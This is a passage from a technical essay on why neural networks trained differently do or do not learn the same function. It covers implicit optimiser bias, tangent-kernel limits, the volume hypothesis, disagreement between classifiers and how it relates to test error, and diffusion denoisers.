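Changing the optimiser can change the fit too. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's past gradients. In this example, that makes both weights move equally fast, so from zero they reach $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$ and the prediction at $(1,0)$ is about 1.67. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a classification problem on which gradient descent has zero test error, while AdaGrad and the related methods Adam and RMSProp have test errors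 that can come arbitrarily close to one half. They also found that the three adaptive methods generalised worse than SGD on several deep networks, even when they did better on the training data.

The starting weights matter less for linear classifiers trained with log loss when a linear boundary can separate the classes. No finite weights reach zero loss, so the weights keep growing and their starting values become negligible. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Soudry and others that gradient descent in this case converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples.

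No rule this simple covers deep networks in general, although very wide networks are an exception. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the theoretical understanding of generalisation in deep learning as still limited, despite much research.

### Very wide networks

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights throughout training:

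$$f_w(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

Here $f_0$ is the function before training, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ lists how strongly the output at $x$ responds to each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input. The dot product $\Theta(x,x')=\nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x')$ is called the tangent kernel. In a finite network it depends on the random starting weights, but at infinite width it becomes deterministic, so networks with the same architecture and the same scale of starting weights share the same kernel.

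Let $X$ be the training inputs and $Y$ their answers. Training to zero squared error then gives

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The term with $Y$ is the smallest-norm kernel fit to the data, which is the same for every seed. The bracket is the random initial function minus a kernel fit to its values at the training inputs. It is zero at every example, so training never corrects it. In the two-weight model that started at $(2,-1)$, the initial function $2x_1-x_2$ was zero at the training input $(1,2)$, so all of it remained after training.

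Widening a network improves the linear approximation but doesn't remove the bracketed term. For a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network of width $m$ and its linear approximation is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so making the network 100 times wider cuts the gap to about a tenth. When Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on 128 handwritten digits, the change in the tangent kernel during training fell almost in proportion to $1/m$. But with the usual scaling of starting weights, $f_0$ remains random even at infinite width, so two infinitely wide networks with different seeds learn different functions. Their expected squared difference at an input is twice the variance of the bracketed term there.

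Averaging the outputs of $k$ such networks divides this variance by $k$. More data can also reduce it. The bracket is the error of a kernel fit to noise-free values, so it should vanish as the data become dense if the tangent kernel behaves like the Sobolev kernels for which Ehring and colleagues proved convergence. The labels don't appear in the bracket, so at infinite width wrong labels shift every seed's function by the same amount, and two networks can agree closely while both are wrong.

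### When the smallest norm leaves a choice

The smallest-norm kernel fit is unique because the average of two different fits with equal norms would also fit the data and have a smaller norm. This argument fails for the weights of an ordinary ReLU network. Take one input and the examples $(-2,2)$, $(-1,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. Two networks with two hidden units each fit them exactly:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x),\qquad g(x)=1+\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,-x-1).$$

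The first is $|x|$, and the second has a flat bottom between $-1$ and 1. At $x=0$ they give 0 and 1, respectively. The constants added inside and outside the units are biases, which developers often leave out of the norm. Both networks have input weights of 1 and $-1$ and output weights of 1, so without the biases, the squared weights in each add up to 4.

No ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit these points with a smaller sum of squared weights. The slope must rise from $-1$ or less on the left to 1 or more on the right, a change of at least 2. A unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$ changes the slope by $|ab|$, which is at most $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$. So this sum must be at least 4, and $f$ and $g$ are both smallest-norm fits.

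When the network has a single input, this kind of choice exists wherever the straight-line fit through the examples turns in the same direction at two neighbouring examples, because the network can then move the bend between them. Counting the biases would make $|x|$ the smaller solution here, since its biases are all zero. Two developers who both ask for the smallest weights could therefore get different functions if only one of them counts the biases.

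### Networks of different widths

Networks in the linear regime also can't adapt their internal features to the data, which is one reason practical networks do better. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues used maximal update parameterisation, a different scaling of the starting weights and learning rates that lets even infinitely wide networks learn features. They compared the outputs of networks of different widths on individual test inputs throughout training.

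Convolutional networks with 128 or more channels per layer had nearly the same loss and nearly the same outputs on each test image after a single pass through five million CIFAR-like images. As width increased, the outputs moved steadily closer to those of the widest network. Comparable agreement required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, over four passes with heavy augmentation, and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Developers use networks of these widths in practice. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency with the scaling that leads to the tangent-kernel limit.

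On ImageNet and text, networks of different widths agreed early in training but less so later, as narrow networks fell behind wider ones. Vyas and colleagues attribute this to variance between seeds, which falls in proportion to $1/\text{width}$, and to a bias of narrow networks. Averaging several networks removes only the variance. A single wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones, so the narrow networks were consistently learning a different function from the wide one.

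Repeating the data reduced agreement in some respects. After many passes over 200,000 of the CIFAR-like images, performance on the training set still differed between the widest networks, though performance on test images converged. When Vyas and colleagues mislabeled half of a set of 50,000 images, test performance also varied considerably with width, results varied much more between random seeds, and some averages of narrow networks outperformed averages of wider ones. Label noise therefore greatly reduced agreement between networks of practical size, although it had not done so in the infinite-width formula.

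These experiments are good evidence that width alone eventually stops mattering, at least for a fixed amount of training. They don't cover training time and width growing together, and every comparison was between networks of the same kind. The function that wide networks agree on may still depend on the architecture, the learning rate and the order of the data.

### Gradient descent or the architecture?

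Researchers disagree about whether the preference for functions that generalise comes mainly from the optimiser or from the architecture. Those who favour the architecture usually argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among all weight settings with zero training error, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any search would find one that does. If the preference does come mainly from the architecture, developers can change optimisers without changing the learned function much.

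Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether SGD favours the same functions as randomly sampling weights that fit the training data. They used SGD to train a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell odd from even in 10,000 handwritten digits, and each time recorded its labels for 100 test images. They then used the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks to estimate how often randomly sampled weights would give each set of labels. Of the roughly $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible sets, the same few tens made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities for each of these sets typically matched to within a factor of ten.

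The figure of $10^{30}$ makes the comparison look more remarkable than it is, because both methods had an average test error below 2% and only 166,751 sets of labels contain three errors or fewer. Some images are also much harder than others, so accurate networks tend to make the same mistakes. Still, a few tens out of 166,751 is a strong concentration, and two methods with the same accuracy could have concentrated on different sets. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture has the main effect and that the optimiser, batch size and learning rate have smaller but measurable effects.

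In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until they found a network that fit every training example. With few training examples, this guess-and-check method reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports related results for an image classifier trained with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. All of them generalised far better than a linear model. The paper attributes this largely to the geometry of the loss function.

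In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a problem with Chiang and colleagues' comparison. The starting weights were so large that the loss was low by the time SGD had all the labels right, so training practically stopped with the boundary still close to the examples. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 2,000 small convolutional networks, fitted to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD had a test accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change the labels it predicts.

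They also varied the networks' width and depth. Extra width helped SGD but hardly affected random fits, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Extra depth hurt both about equally, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives theoretical support for part of this. It proves that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, random fits get worse with width, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, but improve with depth.

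Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny datasets. Pakman and colleagues studied larger ones, using networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. They estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy by taking a random walk through the weight settings that avoids combinations it has already visited often. On handwritten digits, the most common test accuracy among networks of their basic architecture that fit the training images was 28.5% with 30 images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so its advantage shrank from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5.

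The gap shrank in most of their comparisons, but for a deeper network on the same digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points as the number of images rose from 300 to 600. Pakman and colleagues suggest that earlier findings differ because the studies used different amounts of data. They cite a 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and others that used larger training sets, in which the most common networks that fit the data often did as well as or better than those trained with carefully tuned SGD. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) likewise reports very high test accuracy where the volume of fits was largest, in a small network that separates two-dimensional spirals.

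This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for agreement is weaker than the evidence for similar accuracy. With 600 training images, a typical random fit and a typical gradient-trained network disagree on at least 13.5% of test images. Networks with the same test accuracy can also differ in ways that appear only with further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) by random sampling with networks that learned it using the optimiser AdamW. After both kinds memorised new noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, but the AdamW networks fell to about 75%.

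### When different biases wash out

A short calculation shows how much data it takes to overcome an unhelpful bias. Suppose that the labels contain no errors and that random weights, drawn from some fixed distribution, compute the correct function with probability $p$. As in the earlier counting argument, a function that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the weight settings that fit but are this wrong have, on average, at most that total probability. All the settings that fit have a total probability of at least $p$. Therefore

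$$\Pr\big[\text{a random fit is wrong on more than a share }\varepsilon\big]\le \frac{e^{-\varepsilon n}}{p},$$

which is at most $\delta$ once

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\ln(1/p)$ replaces $\ln|H|$, so the bound depends on how often random weights give the correct function instead of how many functions the architecture can express. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a related bound that replaces $p$ with the probability that random weights fit the training set, so it holds even if the network can't compute the correct function.

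Enough data can overcome even a large difference in bias between two architectures. Suppose one gives the correct function a probability of $2^{-1000}$ and the other gives it only $2^{-10{,}000}$. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, about 70,000 examples are enough for the first, and about ten times as many, 694,000, are enough for the second. With 694,000 examples, random fits from the two architectures disagree on at most 2% of inputs, with a probability of at least 98%.

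It might not if the networks grow with the data, because $p$ can then shrink as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Suppose, though, that the data are error-free and a ReLU network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can approximate the target closely. Madhow and Wang show that a random fit of width $W$ and depth $D$ then very probably misses the target by more than a set tolerance on a share of inputs of at most order $wdWD/n$, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling both $W$ and $D$ multiplies the number of weights by about eight but this bound by only four. Random fits from two such architectures therefore converge on the same function if $WD$ grows more slowly than the dataset for both, even if one network is much larger than the other.

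Developers don't draw weights at random, but the calculation extends to any training procedure that is not too strongly biased towards bad fits. If a procedure is at most $C$ times as likely as random sampling to produce any given fitting function, the bound on the probability of a bad fit grows by a factor of $C$. For $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, about 230 more examples offset this increase. Mingard and colleagues found roughly tenfold differences between SGD and random sampling for the functions they could sample, but they couldn't measure how often SGD produces the rare, inaccurate functions that matter most. The initialization that Liu and colleagues built from random labels shows that $C$ can be enormous.

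The calculation no longer holds when some labels are wrong, because the correct function doesn't fit the data and $p$ is therefore no longer a lower bound on the probability of a fit. Two biases can then lead to different functions however much data there is, although stopping training before the models fit the noise can prevent this.

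## How often trained classifiers disagree

How often two equally accurate classifiers disagree depends on how much their errors overlap. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs never disagree if they make the same errors, and they disagree on 10% of inputs if they never err together. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if their errors are independent, they disagree on $2\times0.95\times0.05=9.5\%$ of inputs. Two such classifiers with nothing in common except their accuracy would therefore still agree on 90.5% of inputs.

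### Correcting for chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that removes this effect. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to these two numbers:

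$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The error-overlap score $\kappa$ is 0 when two classifiers' errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, 1 when they err on exactly the same inputs, and negative when their errors overlap less than chance predicts. If two yes-or-no classifiers, each 95% accurate, disagree on 4% of inputs, they agree on 96%, while chance predicts 90.5%, so $\kappa=(0.96-0.905)/0.095\approx0.58$. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that the numerator is twice the covariance between one classifier being right and the other being right, so $\kappa$ depends on which inputs each one fails on.

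With three or more classes, $\kappa$ can overstate agreement, because it counts two wrong answers as a match even if one is "truck" and the other is "ship".

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using ordinary photographs and altered images such as line drawings and silhouettes. The networks shared far more errors than expected by chance, even when their architectures differed. The highest agreement beyond chance, $\kappa = 0.793$, was between an 18-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, which connects its layers differently. The networks' errors resembled each other's much more than they resembled people's. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, $\kappa$ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and a 50-layer ResNet.

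Small differences in $\kappa$ mean little, however. Some of these tests used only 160 images. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy would each make eight errors on them, and if they shared five errors instead of four, $\kappa$ would rise from 0.47 to 0.61. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) computed confidence intervals for published values and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to distinguish between models.

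### Disagreement about equal to test error

When networks are trained to zero or nearly zero training error, the rate at which two of them disagree is about equal to their test error. Nakkiran and Bansal observed this in pairs of classifiers trained on separate samples, even when the test error was high.

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when two networks train on the same examples, as the convergence claim assumes. They trained 18-layer ResNets on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and controlled what differed between the two runs. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 networks.

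| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Training two networks on the same images reduced their disagreement by only about an eighth. Two networks that saw the same images in the same order, but started from different weights, agreed with each other on 69.3% of test images and with the correct labels on 66.3%. One network's label therefore predicted the other's only slightly better than the correct label did.

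Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement also approximately matched test error on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers, and for other convolutional and fully connected networks. Disagreement tracked even small changes in test error when they varied width, depth or batch size. For networks trained on the same images, test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

A change smaller than reordering the images can also make training runs differ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the starting weights can produce as much variation between runs as changing the random seed, although this depends on how long training lasts.

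For yes-or-no classifiers with equal error $\varepsilon$ and disagreement $d$, the formula for error consistency becomes $\kappa=1-d/(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$. Setting $d=\varepsilon$ gives

$$\kappa=\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 0.47 at $\varepsilon=5\%$ and approaches ½ as the error goes to zero. Disagreement equal to test error therefore puts two accurate classifiers about halfway between independent errors and identical ones.

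### The calibration explanation

Nakkiran and Bansal found that the rate at which networks disagree matches their error rate only on average across images. On many images networks disagree more often than they err, and on many others they err more often than they disagree. This contradicts the simple explanation that every network gets easy images right and guesses at random on hard ones. If that were so, the two rates would match on each image, because a network guessing on a hard image would match another network's guess as often as it matched the correct label.

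Jiang and colleagues explain the cancellation by calibration. They consider many networks trained with different seeds, and treat the share that gives an image a certain label as the group's confidence in that label. The group is calibrated if these shares match how often the labels are correct. For example, among all images that 90% of the networks call "cat" and 10% call "dog", 90% should be cats and 10% dogs.

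Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$. A network is wrong 10% of the time on the cats and 90% of the time on the dogs, so its average error is also $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=18\%$. The two rates match on average but not on individual images. The same calculation works for every level of confidence, so expected disagreement equals expected test error if the group is calibrated.

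If calibration is only approximate, the gap between the two is at most the calibration error, which adds up the mismatch between confidence and frequency over all levels of confidence and all classes. The table fits this, since the gap is largest where calibration is worst. But the bound is loose. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, the gap was 3.0 percentage points and the bound was 9.8. The theorem also concerns averages over many networks, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why a single pair usually comes so close to the average.

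Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this explanation is nearly circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate the group would have if the correct labels occurred as often as its confidence predicts. Calibration means that they do, so it follows almost immediately that expected disagreement equals expected test error. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which could be used to measure the test error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

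Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, both on the original test set and on a related set from another source. So the bound becomes weaker where a developer would most want to use it. But test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. They object to the explanation and its practical use, but the experimental results remain valid.

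The random forests in Nikolaou's noisy task disagreed far less often than they erred, so the equality isn't a general law of learning either. In terms of the calibration argument, forests trained on that task are badly overconfident as a group. Nearly all give the same label, and that label is wrong far more often than one would expect from their agreement.

These results all measure disagreement between predicted labels. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) points out that this disagreement can behave quite differently from the difference between output probabilities, especially when the models have low confidence, as on ImageNet.

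### How much more data helps

If disagreement is about equal to test error, more data will reduce disagreement between two networks only as fast as it reduces their test error. Suppose test error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Cutting disagreement from 5% to 0.5% then takes 100 times as much data. If test error falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, it takes 10,000 times as much.

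As the dataset grows, such classifiers converge on the same function only if their test error goes to zero. Noisy labels keep test error above zero, so the classifiers continue to disagree unless early stopping or voting breaks the link between disagreement and test error.

The counting argument shows only that disagreement is at most twice the test error. In the experiments, it was about equal to the test error. Networks that share a training set therefore agree more often than their accuracy alone requires, but in most cases where they agree, both are right.

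### Equal accuracy without equal predictions

Test accuracy hardly changes between runs, so it is a poor guide to these differences. For each of several training lengths, Jordan trained a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 passes over the data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst of these runs were 1.4 points apart.

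Even this small spread was mostly luck. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, they beat the average by only 0.02 points. By his estimate, accuracy over the whole data distribution has a standard deviation of just 0.033 points between runs, and he found a similar figure for ImageNet. (The networks were less uniform when he stopped training after four passes, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.52 points.)

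Individual predictions varied much more. One test image got the correct label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If errors on the two images were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Across the test set, knowing that a network got one image wrong barely helped predict whether it would get another wrong. Different networks' errors still overlap, because every network is likely to fail on a difficult image, but whether a particular run fails on it is close to an independent coin toss weighted by the image's difficulty.

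These coin tosses explain how accuracy can stay nearly constant while predictions change. Let $q_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. Two runs differ in whether they get it right with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Write $d$ for the average of this over $n$ test images. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)=\frac{d}{2n}.$$

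With $d=5\%$ and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points. Two such networks would disagree on about 500 images, but their accuracies would usually be within a few tenths of a point of each other.

For yes-or-no tasks, $d$ is the disagreement. If the group of networks is calibrated, the disagreement equals the test error, so the variance is about $\varepsilon/2n$. Jordan checked this on the 511 tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula predicted the spread of test errors almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$).

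When a regularised linear model was trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points, because its loss has a single minimum that every run approaches. Jordan further trained BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, on a small dataset of sentence pairs in 1,000 separate runs. Its true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-Base, so the BERT-Large runs differed in overall quality as well as in which errors they made.

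### Networks learn in a similar order

Networks also tend to learn the same examples first. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. After each pass over the data, they recorded the share of networks that labelled each image correctly. After a few passes, this share was near 0 or near 1 for most images, whereas it would have been near the average accuracy for most images if the networks had learned independently. As training continued, images moved from near 0 to near 1.

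To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images that networks learn early score high. The scores from two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, even though AlexNet's final error was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet learns, then learned others. The order in which networks learned images also stayed nearly the same when the researchers trained groups of networks on different parts of a training set.

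This common order depends on both the data and the kind of model:

- Networks trained on random labels memorised the examples in different orders.
- Networks trained to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points learned them in unrelated orders, and an artificial set of striped patterns also gave no clear common order.
- AdaBoost, which adds up many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. With features from a trained network as its inputs, the correlation was 0.05.

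Hacohen and colleagues conclude that neural networks learn similar classification functions. The evidence that networks learn examples in a similar order is strong, but the correlation between the average scores of groups of networks can be close to 1 while individual networks disagree. For example, the same images could be borderline for every group, while each network's answer on them depends on its random seed.

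Decision regions, the areas of input space that receive each label, show a similar pattern. Somepalli and others (2022) mapped these regions on planes that each pass through three images. Repeated runs of one architecture gave very similar maps, especially for wide networks, while changing the architecture visibly moved the boundaries. For networks barely large enough to fit their training data, the regions broke into many small pieces that changed from run to run. Because the planes consist mostly of blends of images, this test mostly compares models on inputs outside the data distribution.

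### Why ensembles still work

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random starts made clearly different predictions. Networks saved at different points of a single training run made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. None of the methods they tried for sampling around one trained network produced as much variety as training from different random starts. They suggest that this variety is why ensembles of separately trained networks do so well.

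By the midpoint identity, averaging models can lower squared loss only if they disagree, so the success of ensembles is evidence of disagreement. Jordan reduced the accuracy of single networks to about 87.5% by either removing data augmentation or removing 80% of the training images. A large ensemble of the networks trained without augmentation reached 91.2%, while an ensemble of those trained on fewer images reached 89.8%. Since the single networks were equally accurate, how much they disagree probably depends on how they were trained and not on test error alone.

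More recent work separates differences in weights from differences in predictions. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes how members of an ensemble reliably end up in different basins, which are low-loss regions of weight space separated by regions of high loss. But if two runs share the early part of training and then see the data in different orders, they often end in the same basin, and averaging their weights gives a network with low loss. Two studies from 2026 contain evidence that sharing a basin is neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to compute nearly the same function.

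### Agreement across barriers and disagreement without them

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained 50 small transformers to predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. An elliptic curve is a curve with an equation such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Its rank measures how plentiful its points with rational coordinates are, with finitely many at rank 0 and infinitely many at rank 1. Each input was a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces, each based on how many solutions the equation has modulo a particular prime.

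Konda used 62,298 curves, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The 50 networks had about 500,000 weights each and differed only in their seeds. They were right on 98.7% of the rank-0 curves and 99.5% of the rank-1 curves. On average, two networks agreed on 99.2% of the test curves, and each of the 1,225 pairs agreed on more than 98.8%.

For each pair of networks, Konda moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured accuracy at 21 points. The lowest accuracy on each path averaged about 44%, worse than guessing, and no path stayed accurate. These drops in accuracy don't show that the functions differ, because Konda did not first match up the hidden units of the two networks. Reordering the units is enough to cause a drop between networks that compute the same function, as with the two-unit network whose average computed a different function.

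Konda concludes that all 50 networks effectively compute the same function, with small independent errors. That is fair for most purposes, but the networks agree no more closely than the older results would predict. Their test error was about 0.9% and their disagreement was 0.8%, so disagreement was again about equal to test error. Independent errors would have produced a disagreement of about 1.8%, so a typical second network also makes more than half of the first network's errors. Error consistency is about 0.55, slightly above the ½ expected when disagreement equals error. These transformers agree more often than image classifiers mainly because they are more accurate.

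The test was also easier than it looks. About 60% of the test curves had a closely related curve in the training set with the same traces, so the networks had already seen those inputs with the correct answers. The network Konda chose as the most typical was right on 99.7% of these curves and 98.9% of the others. If these networks also disagree more often where they make more errors, they probably agreed on somewhat less than 99.2% of the new inputs.

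Yunis (2026) found the opposite in a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, in a chapter that first appeared in 2022. Yunis started several runs from a shared early phase of training, then continued each with a different data order. If the shared phase was long enough, nearly any weighted average of the final weights had a lower training loss than the networks it came from. There were no loss barriers between the networks, which all lay in one large region of low loss.

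The networks did not all give the same answers, even on the training data. For networks that had not reached zero training error, the set of examples that every network in a region got right was much smaller than the average accuracy would suggest. The set that networks in all the regions got right was smaller still. Yunis infers that the predictions on many examples can flip easily without increasing the loss.

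That conclusion is plausible, but the measure exaggerates the differences between any two networks. If ten networks each get a different 2% of the examples wrong, all ten are right on only 80% of them, although any two disagree on at most 4%. We also can't learn much from the result about networks that fit every training example, because their training predictions can't differ. But it does show that two networks connected by a low-loss path can still make different predictions.

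### When the seed decides

Disagreement between equally accurate classifiers matters when they make decisions about people, because a person's result can depend on the random seed used in training. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) gives the hypothetical example of a medical system in which two training runs of the same model diagnose different diseases from the same symptoms. It reports that differences between the predictions of such models can be as large as the predictions themselves.

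Models can disagree often on a single case. One of Jordan's borderline images received the correct label in 60.7% of runs. If an application that should be approved were approved in the same share of runs, two developers who used the same data and code but different seeds would reach different verdicts on it 48% of the time. Their models would have nearly the same overall accuracy, and neither developer would have reason to think the other's model was better.

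Two classifiers can also assign a label at similar rates but disagree on individual images, so an audit that compares only the rates can miss the disagreement. Nakkiran and Bansal compared how two ImageNet classifiers label dogs, 22.4% of which are terriers. AlexNet labelled 20.9% of the dogs as terriers and ResNet-50 labelled 22.9%. But AlexNet was wrong about whether a dog was a terrier 8.7% of the time and ResNet-50 was wrong 3.1% of the time, so they disagreed on at least 5.6% of the dogs.

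Small differences between models can grow when their predictions affect the data they later train on. *Anti-Distillation* gives the example of online advertising, where a model selects which ads to show and then learns from how people respond. Two copies that begin with slightly different predictions show different ads and collect different data, so their predictions diverge further. The two models then no longer train on the same dataset, even if they did at the start.

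Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable if the hardware and software also behave identically every time. This helps engineers find bugs, but it doesn't make the classifier's decisions less arbitrary, since another seed would have been equally good.

Averaging over seeds reduces disagreement more. For the image that 60.7% of networks label correctly, a majority vote of 101 networks would be right about 99% of the time, so two votes would differ only about 3% of the time. But for an image that most networks get wrong, such as the one that only 36.2% label correctly, voting can make the error consistent. Voting also requires training and running many networks instead of one.

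When a developer is replacing an existing model, a cheaper option is to train the new one partly to imitate the old one's outputs, which is called distillation. Engineers use this to reduce churn, meaning individual predictions that change between versions. The new model may then repeat the old one's mistakes. Developers can also use new data to reconcile two models that disagree, or have a person review the cases on which several networks disagree. The same inputs tend to be difficult for networks of the same kind, so a few training runs should identify many of the cases that need review.

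## Image generators trained on separate data

Betker based his claim partly on image generators, which provide some of the best evidence for it. Two diffusion models trained on sets of photographs with no images in common can turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture.

A diffusion model relies on a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy copy. To train it, a developer repeatedly takes a training image $x$, picks a noise level $\sigma$, and makes a noisy copy $y=x+\sigma z$, where $z$ is independent standard Gaussian noise in every pixel. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|D(y;\sigma)-x\|^2$. The optimal denoiser is the conditional mean, which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, each weighted by its probability given $y$. This average is a blurry mixture of many images when the noise level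 is high and is close to the original when it is low.

To generate a new image, a sampler starts from pure noise at a high level and lowers the level in small steps. A simple deterministic sampler goes from level $\sigma$ to a lower level $\sigma'$ with the update

$$x_{\sigma'}=\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x_\sigma+\Big(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\Big)D(x_\sigma;\sigma).$$

Lowering the noise by 10% therefore moves the image 10% of the way towards the denoiser's current estimate. If the denoiser is optimal, the starting noise level is high and the steps are very small, the generated images follow the same distribution as the clean images. Only the starting noise is random, so the whole model computes a function from noise patterns to images. To compare two models, researchers give both the same starting noise and look at the resulting images.

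### The denoiser that fits the training set exactly

Suppose the only possible clean images are the training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, all equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that $y$ came from each of them, and the conditional mean is

$$D^*(y;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^N w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

This weighted average of training images is the only function that minimises the training loss, as *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) notes. For single-pixel images and a training set containing only $-1$ and $1$, the formula becomes $\tanh(y/\sigma^2)$. At $y=0.3$, it gives 0.29 for $\sigma=1$, 0.83 for $\sigma=0.5$ and almost exactly 1 for $\sigma=0.1$. As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so a sampler ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at $-1$ if it starts below.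 *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes sampling with this denoiser as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training data.

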